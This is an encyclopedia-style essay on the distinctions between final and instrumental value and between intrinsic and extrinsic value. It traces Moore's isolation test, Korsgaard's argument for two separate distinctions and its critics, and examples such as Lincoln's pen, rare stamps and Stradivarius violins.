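# Final and Instrumental Value, Intrinsic and Extrinsic Value

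## Valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and what makes it good. One of its oldest distinctions is between things worth having for their own sake and things worth having for what they lead to. The standard examples are pleasure, which people want for itself, and money, which they want for what it buys. Plato and Aristotle both held that pleasure is good in itself, but not that it is the only thing that is. Hedonists, from Epicurus to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, have held that only pleasure is good in itself.

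The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses an imagined conversation to show how the distinction arises. Someone who is asked whether it is good to help others in time of need says that of course it is, because it is good that their needs are satisfied. Asked why that is good, the speaker might say that it brings them pleasure. Asked what is good about people being pleased, the speaker may name a further good, and the questions can continue, or may answer that it just is good.

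According to the entry, the questions have to end somewhere, because each answer has explained the goodness of one thing by the goodness of another. If helping is good only because satisfied needs are good, and satisfied needs are good only because pleasure is, then pleasure is the source of all the goodness in the chain. If pleasure got its goodness from something else, the explanation would still be incomplete. So there must be something whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything else. Philosophers call such goodness nonderivative and the goodness of the earlier items derivative. The argument depends on the assumption that derivative goodness needs a nonderivative source, which the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, for one, denied.

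A chain of questions about why things are good can also end in more than one kind of goodness. Suppose someone asks why moderate eating and regular exercise are good, and the final answer is that being healthy is simply a good way to be. The speaker might mean that health is good for whoever has it. One can accept that and still deny that a particular villain's good health is a good thing overall. The dispute over ends and means is mostly about what is good, and only indirectly about what is good for someone.

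### Four terms

Final value is the value something has for its own sake, as an end. Instrumental value is the value something has as a means to something else. Intrinsic value depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, the features it has regardless of anything else, while extrinsic value depends at least partly on its relations to other things. For example, a ball's roundness is an intrinsic property, but being loved by a child is a relational one, because the ball would lose it if the child stopped caring, even if the ball itself didn't change.

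Older writing rarely uses all four terms. Writers usually contrasted "intrinsic" with "instrumental" and used "intrinsic" to mean both "for its own sake" and "in itself", until Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that these are two distinctions. The Encyclopedia entry says that "final value" is the more suitable name for the value of things valued for their own sake, but keeps "intrinsic value" because it is the traditional term. Readers therefore have to check which meaning a philosophical text gives to "intrinsic value".

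A thing can matter for the sake of something else without being a means to it in the ordinary causal sense, so "instrumental" is not the exact opposite of "for its own sake", though people often treat it that way. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, mentions a cup of sugar that someone values as part of a cake, and a canary that a miner values as a sign that the air is safe. The canary's value to the miner is derivative, because it depends on the value of safe air, but the bird is not an instrument for producing safe air, because it has no effect on the air.

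Even nonderivative value depends on something in another sense, which is easy to confuse with derivation. Most philosophers hold that whatever has value has it in virtue of features that are not themselves values. The technical term is that value "supervenes" on such features. A pleasant experience, for example, is good because it is pleasant. This answer differs from "because it satisfies their needs", which refers to a second thing whose goodness the speaker must then explain or simply accept. Pleasantness is a feature of the experience itself, so we can give this answer without supposing that the experience gets its goodness from some other good thing.

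The argument that the chain must stop somewhere requires only that the last item not get its goodness from the goodness of something else. It leaves open what kind of feature nonderivative value can depend on. Pleasantness seems to be a feature of the experience itself, but a thing might also be good for its own sake because of its relation to something else.

### Valuing a thing and its being valuable

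The way a person values something may not match the value it has. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007) gives several examples. Money has instrumental value, but a miser foolishly values it for its own sake. A painting has non-instrumental value as the work of Picasso, but a philistine who owns it cares only about impressing his friends. A child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although, in Langton's view, the bear has no value at all. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered what it could do, so a thing can be valuable as a means even when nobody values it.

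Some of these verdicts can be disputed. Someone who thinks that being loved can make a thing good would say that the bear does have value, because the child loves it. But stating that view still requires the distinction, since it is a claim about how the child's attitude affects the bear's worth. Langton also allows that one thing can be valuable, and valued, in several ways at once. A swimmer may swim for her health and also simply love swimming.

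Philosophers disagree about what valuing is, and Tenen sets out several accounts. David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. Michael Smith held that valuing is believing that one has a normative reason, which is a consideration that really does count in favour of something. For T. M. Scanlon, a person who values something takes herself to have reasons to hold positive attitudes towards it and to act in certain ways regarding it. On all three accounts, valuing is more than a passing urge. A man who craves a cigarette but wishes he did not might not value smoking under any of them.

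One long tradition joins the two questions by explaining value in terms of valuing. Franz Brentano, C. D. Broad, W. D. Ross and A. C. Ewing all defended versions of what is now called the fitting-attitude analysis, on which to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude. That attitude can be desire, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* also lists respecting a thing, protecting it, taking pleasure in it and being glad of it. Rabinowicz (2013), in *Value*, extends the analysis to ends and means. An object has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for the sake of its effects. On this analysis, the miser's mistake is that he favours money for its own sake when money does not merit that attitude.

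Brand Blanshard objected that the analysis gets the order of explanation backwards. He thought it is fitting to value a thing because the thing is good, so fittingness cannot explain goodness. Ewing replied that the thing's other features explain both. If an experience is pleasant, for example, its pleasantness explains why it is good and why it is fitting to value it. In another objection, an evil demon threatens to make people suffer severely unless they value him for his own sake. They seem to have an excellent reason to do so, yet the demon is not good. Defenders of the analysis need a principled way to exclude reasons that come from the rewards of having an attitude rather than from anything admirable in its object, and whether they have found one is still disputed.

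The demon example shows at most that some reasons for valuing a thing have no bearing on its value. It does not refute the link between being valuable and meriting a certain response. But neither the analysis nor the chain of whys settles which features can make a thing merit being valued for its own sake. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who published *Principia Ethica* in 1903, gave a strict answer.

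### Moore's isolation test

In the first chapter of that book, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore sorts judgments about what is good into two kinds. To call a thing good as a means is to claim that it will have a certain effect and that this effect is good in itself. To call a thing good in itself is to attribute that same goodness to the thing itself. Moore uses "good in itself", "good as end" and "intrinsic value" interchangeably for this second kind, without comment. He adds that the only questions any ethical discussion can have to settle are which things are good in themselves and which are good as means.

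The book's last chapter, *The Ideal*, explains how to find out which things are good in themselves. We imagine that a thing exists "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the universe. If its existence would still be good, it has intrinsic value. Moore intended this test to correct the common mistake of supposing that whatever people cannot do without must be good in itself. For example, people badly need money, but a universe containing only banknotes would be no better than an empty one.

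Moore's own example of a mere means is freedom. He suggests that nothing very good may be able to exist in this world without it, but still counts it among the things "of no value in themselves". William Frankena included freedom in his list of things good in themselves, one of the longest any philosopher has proposed. The test cannot settle the disagreement, since each can only consult his own judgment about the imagined case. Moore, however, thought that once people understood the question, the answer was so obvious that it risked sounding like a platitude. His answer was that personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things are by far the greatest goods.

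Moore also compared a beautiful object that nobody sees with the conscious enjoyment of beauty. He thought the object alone has negligible value, while the whole experience of enjoying it has great value. This is possible under his principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In his view, then, appreciation can matter enormously without making the object itself any more valuable.

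In *Ethics* (1912), Moore did distinguish "good for its own sake" from "intrinsically good", though on a narrow point. He was setting out a theory on which any whole that contains more pleasure than pain is intrinsically good, even if some of its parts would be worthless alone. If the theory is also to say that only pleasure is good for its own sake, that phrase must apply only to things with no such parts. Moore insists that both expressions imply that the thing would be good "even if it existed quite alone". The two therefore differ in what a good thing may contain, and neither depends on its relations to anything outside it.

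Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, defined a kind of value as intrinsic if a thing's intrinsic nature alone determines whether the thing has it and to what degree. It follows that a thing must have the same intrinsic value at all times and in all circumstances, as long as its nature stays the same, and that anything exactly like it must have that value to the same degree. For example, any patch of colour exactly like a yellow patch must also be yellow, even in a universe with different laws of nature. But a patch with a red ring around it may be exactly like a patch without one, so being surrounded by a red ring does not depend on the patch's nature alone.

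Moore wanted the definition because he thought that people who defend the objectivity of goodness usually want a thing's goodness to depend on what the thing itself is like, which objectivity alone does not guarantee. Suppose that "better" meant "more favoured in the struggle for existence". Which of two types of human being is better would then be an objective matter, but the type that was better in one environment might be worse in another. Moore thought that defenders of objectivity would dislike this result just as much as the view that goodness is a matter of taste. He did not think that value is itself an intrinsic property. A list of all a thing's intrinsic properties would describe it completely without mentioning its value, although its value could not differ unless one of those properties did. He admitted that he could not say what kind of necessity connects a thing's value to its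 intrinsic properties.

Moore's restriction to intrinsic properties was new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that earlier writers had separated goodness as an end from goodness as a means, and had agreed that a thing is not good as an end just because it causes other goods. But they seemed to let other relations count, writing as if a belief could be more valuable because it was true, or a pleasure worse because it belonged to a bad person. Moore excluded every relation to anything outside the thing. The isolation test does the same, since a thing alone in the universe has no such relations. Ross later accepted the restriction, and Ewing argued against it.

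Together, the test and the definition make "for its own sake" and "in itself" look like a single idea. The test removes a thing's effects so that nobody will mistake a means for an end, but because it removes everything else from the universe, it also removes the thing's other relations. Any value that remains can rest only on intrinsic properties, so anyone who identifies ends by this test will necessarily find that all of them are intrinsically good. A thing might fail the test because its value came from the value of its effects, as with the banknotes, or because its value rested on some other relation, even though it wasn't derived from the value of anything else. For example, someone can value true beliefs for their own sake without thinking them useful. But a belief about the weather would not be true in a universe with no weather, so it would lose whatever value its truth gave it.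 On Moore's principles, that extra value could never have belonged to the belief, only to the larger whole made up of the belief and the weather.

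## Korsgaard's argument that there are two distinctions

Moore's isolation test rules out any end that is good because of its relation to something else. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who works mainly on Kant, argued that such ends are possible, and that Kant's theory allows for them while Moore's does not. She discusses the goodness of ordinary things such as friendship, books and health, which she describes as the kind that "marks a thing out as worthy of choice". She sets aside the rightness of actions and the moral worth of people's characters.

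Korsgaard thinks the usual contrast between intrinsic and instrumental goods is false. In a passage that Pakaluk (2007), in *Distinguished Distinctions*, reproduces, she writes that "intrinsic" refers to the "location or source of the goodness", whereas "for its own sake" describes the way someone values the thing. Each phrase has its own opposite. Her argument has seven steps:

1. To call a thing intrinsically good is to say that its goodness has its source in the thing itself. If the goodness comes from some other source, the thing is extrinsically good.
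2. To call a thing an end is to say that people value it for its own sake. If they value it for the sake of something else, they value it as a means.
3. Knowing how people value a thing does not tell us where its goodness comes from.
4. So there are two distinctions here, and "intrinsic" and "instrumental" are not opposites.
5. A thing's goodness can have its source outside the thing, for example in the interest that people take in it.
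6. People can value such a thing for its own sake.
7. So some ends can be extrinsically good.

Steps 1 to 4 concern only what the words mean. A philosopher could accept them and still hold that only intrinsically good things are worth having as ends. Fletcher (2008) points out in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value* that this would be a substantive view about value, which the term "intrinsic value" does not imply. Moore held such a view. Korsgaard counts both Moore and Kant as philosophers who kept the two distinctions apart and disagreed about whether there are any extrinsically good ends.

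Rabinowicz and Ronnow-Rasmussen (1999) accept the conclusion but think this way of reaching it is misdirected, because "source" is ambiguous. Suppose that smooth pebbles are good only because people like smoothness. Being liked might be the feature that makes a pebble good, in which case its goodness would be extrinsic. Or people's liking might explain why smoothness makes things good, while the pebble itself is still good because it is smooth. Korsgaard's argument depends on the first reading. On the second, a pebble could be good because of what it is like in itself, even if all value ultimately depends on people.

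### Four possible combinations

If the two distinctions are independent, they can combine in four ways.

| | People value it as an end | People value it as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsically good** | A good will, according to Kant | A person whom a schemer uses for his own plans |
| **Extrinsically good** | Happiness, according to Kant; a mink coat, according to Korsgaard | Money, tools, chores |

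Nobody disputes that money and tools are extrinsically good and that people value them as means. Most philosophers also agree that something is both intrinsically good and an end, though they disagree about what it is. Kant thought it was the good will, while a hedonist would say it is pleasure.

The schemer, one of Langton's examples, shows that people can value an intrinsically good thing as a mere means. This is unsurprising, since people can value things badly. The case would be more controversial if the columns recorded how people *ought* to value things. Philosophers almost always assume that whatever is intrinsically good is also good for its own sake. The usual exception is Moore's 1912 remark about wholes with worthless parts.

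The main dispute is over ends that are extrinsically good. Moore would say that people may value such things as ends but are mistaken to do so, like the miser with his money. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether an end must have intrinsic value. The idea that an end can be extrinsically good may be much older than Kant. In the discussion following Pakaluk's post, Eric Brown argued that Stoic ethics is unintelligible without it. The Stoics thought that health makes no difference to whether a life goes well, but on Brown's reading they considered it conditionally valuable as an end.

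### Valuing and having value

The rows of this grid concern the goodness a thing has, while the columns concern people's attitudes. Pakaluk takes this as a sign that "something has gone wrong", or at least that Korsgaard is not drawing two distinctions in the same thing. Langton makes the same observation but offers what she calls a friendly amendment.

She argues that each of Korsgaard's distinctions leaves something out. Rudolph treasures his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, not for its own sake or for its effects, so he fits neither of Korsgaard's two ways of valuing. Penicillin was useful long before anyone valued it, so being instrumentally good must be a way of having value as well as a way of being valued.

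Langton's solution is to apply the same distinction both to the value things have and to the way people value them. A thing can have value in itself or from another source, and instrumental value is the kind of extrinsic value that comes from a thing's effects. Likewise, a person can value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else, and valuing it for its effects is one way of doing the latter. On this scheme, "final" describes only attitudes. When other philosophers say that a thing has extrinsic final value, Langton takes them to mean that someone values an extrinsically valuable thing for its own sake. She doubts that their favourite examples, such as the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, fit even that description.

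Korsgaard has a good reply. She said at the start that she was concerned with what makes a thing worthy of choice, so we can read "valued for its own sake" as "worth valuing for its own sake". Both distinctions then concern value, and a thing can have final value whether or not anyone notices. But this reading makes her argument harder to complete, because she must now show that people can be right to value extrinsically good things as ends. It is easy to show that people *do* value them this way, since any miser is an example.

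### What goes wrong without the second distinction

Korsgaard argues in part that philosophers who merge the two distinctions have only two options, both bad. If they say that being intrinsically good is just being valued as an end, then whatever people happen to want for its own sake is intrinsically good, and goodness is only a matter of what people want. If they say instead that intrinsic goodness alone makes something an end, then the goodness of an end has nothing to do with whether anyone cares about it. Langton reports that Korsgaard finds this option obscurely metaphysical.

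Chess shows why someone might want a third option. Chess doesn't seem worth playing simply because somebody wants to play it, since people can want worthless things. It seems just as odd to say that chess would be good in a universe whose inhabitants had no interest in games. If ends can be extrinsically good, chess can be worth playing for its own sake while its value depends on the interest people take in it. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard calls her view of ends "rationalist", to distinguish it from "subjectivism" and "objectivism".

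Merging the distinctions also creates a problem about pleasure. If every extrinsic good is a means, then anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant is a mere means to pleasure. A song would then be valuable in the same way as the concert ticket. Most listeners would reject that, because they want to hear this particular song and would not accept an equally pleasant massage instead.

Korsgaard also gives the examples of mink coats, handsome china and gorgeously enamelled frying pans, which Fletcher quotes. A coat has value only because some creatures get cold, so its value is conditional. But someone who longs for a mink coat wants more than the warmth a cheap anorak would supply. Korsgaard says it would be absurd to call the coat "a mere instrument, just because its value is conditioned". People can value such things "for their own sakes under the condition of their usefulness".

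Other philosophers have questioned whether the coat really is an end. Even if it is, the example depends on treating a condition of value as a source of value, and these can differ. Langton borrows Jonathan Dancy's example of jokes that are funny only when the person they make fun of is in the room, though that person is not the source of the humour. Similarly, warmth might be a condition of the coat's being worth wanting for its own sake, while its softness and sheen make it worth wanting.

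### The good will and happiness

Kant's view of happiness is a more serious example. He held that only a good will, roughly the will to do what morality requires because morality requires it, is good without any condition. Its worth is unaffected by its usefulness or its failures. Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it good only when a good will accompanies it. He thought that an impartial spectator could take no delight in the uninterrupted prosperity of someone with no trace of a good will. So on his view happiness is not intrinsically good, though many philosophers have concluded that it must be because everyone wants it for its own sake. In Korsgaard's summary, goodness "flows into the world from the good will", and the highest good is virtue together with happiness in proportion to it.

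A follower of Moore can agree with all these verdicts but describe them differently. Moore's principle of organic unities allows us to say that a virtuous person's being happy is a whole with great intrinsic value, even if happiness alone has none, so no extrinsically good end is involved. Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, reports Korsgaard's objection that this obscures the relations inside the whole that give it its value, without showing that the happiness is good *because of* the virtue and not the other way round. Bradley thinks Thomas Hurka answered this objection effectively. Since both descriptions fit the same cases, the example of happiness does not prove that there are extrinsically good ends. Korsgaard's advantage, if she has one, is that her account explains why the combination is good.

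Korsgaard explains this by claiming that choice confers value. Langton lists three ways in which the value of happiness could depend on a good will: happiness might help the will to do its duty, the will might deserve happiness, or the will might choose happiness as an end and thereby make it good. Korsgaard relies on the third. Langton thinks Kant plainly meant desert, since he repeatedly calls virtue "the worthiness to be happy". If desert is the condition, happiness is still extrinsically good, but nobody makes it good by choosing it.

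### From conferring value to having it

Korsgaard uses the idea of conferred value to explain why people matter, as well as in her account of happiness. She published the argument in full in 1986 and restates it in *Valuing Our Humanity* (Korsgaard 2021). Rational beings choose an end only if they think it good. But we mostly choose what we feel inclined towards, and such things are not good in themselves. So we must suppose that our rational choice makes them good. We thereby credit ourselves with a power to confer value, and so with a fundamental kind of value. To be consistent, we must credit other people with the same. Korsgaard summed this up by calling humanity, by which Kant meant the capacity to set ends through rational choice, "the unconditioned condition of all value".

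Imagine that Ana decides to learn the cello. Langton thinks the argument can fail at every step:

- Ana could regard her decision as rational without regarding the end as good.
- She could think the end good without thinking that she made it good. Perhaps she believes that playing music is worthwhile whoever chooses it.
- She could credit herself with the power to confer value and deny it to others.
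- She could grant that other people have this power without thinking that they have intrinsic value.
- She could believe that they have intrinsic value and be wrong.

The step from conferring value to having it is especially weak. A source need not share the qualities of what comes from it. War can produce good poets without being good, and people who paint things blue need not be blue themselves. Even if whatever confers value had to be valuable, its value wouldn't have to be *unconditional*.

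Langton describes a defence by the Kant scholar Allen Wood. Manure causes roses to exist, but it doesn't make their beauty valuable. Conferring value is more like giving authoritative advice. If Ana takes a recommendation as binding because of who gave it, she must already respect that person's authority. This answers the manure example, but Langton notes that Korsgaard may not be able to use it. Wood is a realist who thinks the authority exists before anyone respects it, while Korsgaard wants to explain value in terms of valuing.

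In 2021 Korsgaard replied that she no longer needs the general claim that a condition of all value must itself be valuable. She relies instead on the idea that to value a person is to confer value on their choices and interests. So if Ana treats the cello as worth pursuing just because it interests her, she is already valuing herself. Nobody values manure in this way, because manure has no interests.

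That is an improvement, but Ana could still deny that her interest was her only reason, and say that she took up the cello because music is beautiful. The reply also establishes only that Ana *values* herself when she acts, which is less than the original argument promised. Korsgaard accepts this. She writes that she once thought the argument showed that humanity has something like intrinsic value, and now thinks it shows that valuing anything else presupposes valuing ourselves. She has therefore given up the inference from conferring value to having unconditional value.

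### Is conferred value objective?

Langton disagrees with Korsgaard most deeply about objectivity. Her test comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love a thing because it is good or whether it is good because they love it. An umpire who calls a player out is trying to judge correctly whether the player is out, while a boss who fires an employee by shouting "Out!" makes it true that the employee is out. Langton counts value as objective only if valuing is like the umpire's call. If rational choice makes happiness good, choosing is more like firing someone, and the value of happiness is subjective by this test.

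Korsgaard uses "objectively" differently, calling a thing objectively good if it is unconditionally good or if its goodness depends on a condition that is met. Langton replies that almost anything could count as objectively good by this definition. Suppose that strawberry ice cream is good on condition that I like it. If I do like it, it is objectively good, and even the most thorough subjectivist would count as an objectivist.

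Korsgaard can answer that her condition demands much more than liking something. The choice must be rational and made by someone with a good will, so a passing taste for ice cream is not enough. This restores a difference between good ends and things people merely want. Her view still fails Langton's test, because it makes the goodness of ends depend on choice. But Langton admits that some philosophers would accept a weaker standard of objectivity, and Korsgaard's view could meet one that requires only that people can be mistaken about what is good.

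### Maria von Herbert

Langton tests the view against the real case of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who studied Kant's work and wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. She said his writings had kept her from ending her life but gave her nothing to live for. In a second letter, in 1793, she described a "vast emptiness" inside and around her. Nothing attracted her, and she felt superfluous.

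Langton argues that it would surely be good for Maria to be happy, even though she no longer desires or chooses happiness. But if happiness gets its value from being chosen, it seems to have no value for her.

Korsgaard (2025) offers an answer in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*. She holds that everything good must be good *for* someone, and that what is good for someone depends on what kind of creature they are. A carrot is good for a rabbit, but not for a cat, because it meets a rabbit's nutritional needs. Friendship is good for people because it suits something in human nature. By the same reasoning, happiness remains good for Maria while she is indifferent to it, and anyone who loves her can see that. Her choice no longer makes happiness good for her, but choice still matters on this view, since only creatures who act can see what is good for someone as something they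 ought to bring about. The answer works because it abandons much of the 1983 idea that the value of ends comes from people's interest in them.

The case also raises the question of Maria's own worth. After 1983 Korsgaard came to think that human beings, too, have value because they confer it on themselves. Langton first shows that this view is consistent, even though it sounds as if people have intrinsic value because they have extrinsic value. Value that I confer on myself passes Moore's isolation test, since I could have it if I existed alone. It depends on a relation, but one that I have to myself, as when I deceive myself. Such value is intrinsic but conditional, so "intrinsic" and "unconditional" do not mean the same thing, although Korsgaard treated them as equivalent in 1983. By the same reasoning, value can be both intrinsic and subjective, which Moore had thought impossible.

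Maria does not value herself, so if her worth depends on her valuing herself, she has none, and her despairing judgment about herself is correct. Langton finds this conclusion intolerable. It is also far from the view of Kant, who held that our dignity is inalienable, so that not even our own attitudes can remove it. Korsgaard came close to accepting the conclusion when she wrote that value exists only if life is worth living, and that this "depends on what we do". Langton adds that Kant explicitly denied that anyone, even God, could be the author of the moral law.

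Korsgaard can reply in two ways. First, she can depart from Kant where she believes his position requires it, because she has asked what he thinks "or should a Kantian think". Second, by 2021 she held that we *necessarily* place value on ourselves, because we express that value whenever we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing. Whatever Maria believed about herself, she treated her own concerns as important when she wrote letters, asked for help and wanted an answer. Langton anticipated this kind of reply. Kant probably did think it impossible for people not to value themselves, but value that depends on a condition is conditional even if the condition always holds. The second reply can therefore show that Maria has worth, but not that her worth is unconditional.

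### Do Moore and Kant mean the same thing?

Bradley thinks the followers of Moore and Kant are talking past each other, whereas the discussion above assumes that Moore and Kant disagree about one kind of value. Followers of Moore usually attribute intrinsic value to states of affairs, such as someone's being pleased. This value comes in degrees and can be negative, and adding more of it makes the world better, other things being equal. Followers of Kant attribute intrinsic value to persons, and sometimes to animals or paintings. They think a thing either has it or lacks it, and that the right response is respect, which does not require us to bring more such things into existence. Bradley says that if someone denied that mass comes in degrees, we would suspect that they lacked the concept of mass, and he thinks something similar has happened with intrinsic value.

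The two concepts also have different uses. We need a value that comes in degrees to rank lives or worlds from best to worst, and a value that nobody may trade off against other goods to explain why we may not treat a person however we like. Bradley illustrates the difference with three states of affairs, in which Jane is mildly happy for ten seconds, extremely happy for ten years, and extremely unhappy for ten years. She is equally present in all three, so her own worth cannot explain why the second is so much better than the others. The goodness of her happiness must be a different kind of value from her worth, even if her happiness would not matter unless she did.

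On this account, Moore and Korsgaard's Kant hardly disagree about deserved happiness. Moore's followers can call it intrinsically good, while Korsgaard calls it extrinsically but objectively good, and both can mean that it makes the world better.

Korsgaard seems to have had a single concept in mind, because she wrote that the world is always better for containing a good will, whatever the will brings about. Bradley finds this incredible, because an additional good will might somehow cause the extermination of the human race, including many other good wills. He thinks it more charitable to read Kant as saying that a good will deserves respect whatever its effects. But Korsgaard could reply that she meant only the will's own contribution, apart from its consequences. Moore's followers make the same qualification about pleasure, which they consider intrinsically good even when it leads to disaster.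 If that is what she meant, the two sides are talking about the same kind of value, at least in this case.

Korsgaard now has a more radical reply, which is that everything good must be good for someone. If so, nothing makes the world better without being better for someone in it, and Moore's concept would be intelligible but apply to nothing. Bradley's argument allows for this, since he claims only that there are two concepts and accepts that one may not pick out any property. The dispute would then be about which concept we should use. Tucker (2017) argues in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* that Moore's is the fundamental one.

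Korsgaard concedes that her position has results that seem "perhaps even wildly counterintuitive", and she sets out to make them acceptable. She imagines one world in which everyone has enough and lives under a constitutional democracy, and another that is overcrowded, poor and full of tyrannies. If the two worlds have entirely different inhabitants, the first is not better for anyone, so we seem to have no grounds for calling it better. Nor can we add up the good of different people, because the total need not be good for anyone. These results also cast doubt on her 1983 claim that a good will always makes the world a better place, since she would now have to say for whom it is better.

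## Things valued for their own sake because of their history or relations

Separating final from intrinsic value would make little practical difference if every good end were good because of its intrinsic properties. Korsgaard offered the mink coat as a counterexample, but a coat is hard to judge because it keeps its owner warm and is also pleasant to touch and look at. Other philosophers have looked for things that are no longer useful, or never were, and that seem to matter because of their history or rarity.

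### A stamp, a pen, a dress and a forest

In 1965 Monroe Beardsley discussed a stamp that collectors prize because it is rare. Rarity is a relational property. Beardsley pointed out that the Post Office could take it away by printing a few hundred million more copies, without changing the original stamp. He thought the stamp was not valuable for the sake of anything else. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) that he would not call it valuable for its own sake either, because it could lose its value without changing. They reply that this begs the question by assuming that a thing can be valuable for its own sake only because of properties it would keep whatever happened elsewhere.

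In 1998, Shelly Kagan gave the example of the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared enslaved people in the rebelling states free. The pen once did a great deal of good as an instrument, but nobody needs it for that any more. In a passage that Tucker quotes, Kagan suggests that "we might want to" say that the pen's part in that event makes it reasonable to value it for its own sake now, and that destroying it would make the world poorer.

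Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also give the examples of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, Napoleon's hat, and a gun from the battle of Verdun. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means to an indirect connection with someone its owner admires. They reply that a wish for such a connection may help cause the owner's attitude to the dress without making that attitude instrumental. One way to check is to offer the owner a swap. If the dress were only a means to feeling close to Diana, a devoted fan should happily exchange it for something that made them feel slightly closer, such as a handwritten letter. Some fans would, but others would want to keep the dress.

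In 1992, John O'Neill gave the example of a wilderness that people value because no human being has altered it. This is a relation to human beings, even though it consists in their absence. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that we could go on valuing a forest that nobody could ever reach, so its value need not depend on putting visitors in touch with untouched nature. This makes the wilderness a clearer case than the dress, since nobody has to own, see or use it.

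O'Neill also mentions rare species, which conservationists make a special effort to protect. Ben Bradley has suggested another explanation, that a rare species contributes to a more varied whole and the extra value belongs to that whole. In a similar case from Roderick Chisholm, looking at a beautiful painting and then listening to beautiful music is better than looking at the painting and then at an exact copy of it, even if each experience would be equally good alone. The variety makes the sequence better without making the music itself any better.

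Environmental writers often say that nature has intrinsic value when they mean only that it is not merely a means to human ends. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, argues that this wording has led them into positions open to needless objections. She thinks they should instead say that most value in nature is objective but extrinsic. This combination is coherent because, for example, a species' rarity depends on how many members it has, not on anyone's wishes.

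None of these examples proves that anything has extrinsic final value. Michael Zimmerman asks why rarity should make a stamp valuable for its own sake when its other relational properties, such as helping people to communicate, do not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry but don't answer it. They note that the same question arises about intrinsic properties, since only some of those make a thing valuable. They want only to establish what kind of value the dress has if someone is right to value it in this way.

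### Does rarity add value?

Rarity is the most disputed of these examples. Bradford (2023), in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, argues that being rare or unique does not increase a thing's value for its own sake, which she calls "intrinsic value", following older usage. People say that every snowflake is unique, but nobody thinks this makes snowflakes precious. Snowflakes lack the right pattern, because a rare thing has to stand out from many others that resemble one another. But standing out in this way is not enough to make a thing valuable. If a machine in a toothbrush factory malfunctions and makes one brush curled like a corkscrew, the brush is unique but worthless. Beardsley and Kagan allowed for such cases by saying that rarity can only increase value that a thing already has.

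Bradford's main argument starts from the common assumption that if something is valuable for its own sake, we have some reason to bring about more of that value. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive. If being unique made a violin more valuable, we would have some reason to destroy all but one of them, and she thinks we have none at all. Someone who thinks uniqueness adds value could reply that the reason exists but is tiny compared with the loss of so many violins. But then being the only one left could add only a tiny amount of value, and we would have hardly more reason to protect the last Stradivarius than to protect one of several. Yet the last one would surely deserve far more elaborate care than these violins get now, when musicians take them on aeroplanes and in taxis.

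The argument depends on the assumption that we have reason to bring about more value. Someone who thinks that value can call for other responses could say that rarity makes a violin more worth cherishing without giving anyone a reason to make it rarer. Bradford answers that this doesn't explain why we should preserve rare things but not produce more of them, or why the reason to preserve them grows so sharply when only one is left.

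Bradford's own explanation, in *Irreplaceable Value* (2024), is that such things have irreplaceable value, which depends on a property that nothing new can acquire. The pianist Glenn Gould is dead, for example, so no other piano can become his. Almost everything has some property like this, including a penny with its own pattern of scratches, so Bradford adds that the property must be central to explaining why the thing is valuable. The dirt in the patina of a two-hundred-year-old chair meets this condition, because the patina would be fake if the dirt were recent. The dust in a sunset cloud has just as particular a history but doesn't meet the condition, because the sunset would be equally beautiful with different dust.

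We cannot make more of what has irreplaceable value, so we have reason to preserve it. On this account, the reason gets stronger as the number of similar things falls, roughly in inverse proportion. But destroying one violin does not make the others better, so nobody has a reason to destroy violins. Bradford admits that she has not fully explained why irreplaceable value should call for preservation.

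Bradford's argument is a stronger objection to the stamp example than to the pen example. A collector who prizes a stamp just because few copies exist is responding to its scarcity, which she thinks adds no value. The pen's importance does not depend on scarcity in this way. If historians found a hundred more pens that Lincoln had owned, this would still be the one he used to sign the Proclamation. Bradford accepts that other extrinsic properties can make a thing valuable for its own sake.

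In the later paper, Bradford also explains how historical and relational properties might make things valuable for their own sake without an endless list of basic goods. Having belonged to Lincoln need not itself be a basic good-making property. Being made during China's Qin dynasty makes a thing an antique, and it might be valuable because it is an antique. Similarly, the pen's history might matter because it gives the pen a more general property, such as having played a part in a great event. Bradford assumes that objects like these are valuable without trying to prove it. She also leaves open whether the value belongs to the objects or to states of affairs in which they exist, which is the subject of much of the dispute about the pen.

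### The pen as the bearer of value

Suppose a clerk used a pen physically identical to Lincoln's to write shopping lists. By Moore's definition, the two pens must have the same intrinsic value. If Lincoln's pen is worth cherishing for its own sake and the clerk's is not, only their histories can explain the difference, so the value of Lincoln's pen is both final and extrinsic.

On the most straightforward reading of Kagan's example, the pen itself bears the value, and its history makes it valuable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count a thing's relations to its own parts among its internal properties, so having four seats is internal to a car. The pen's history is relational in the relevant sense because it involves Lincoln, who was never part of the pen.

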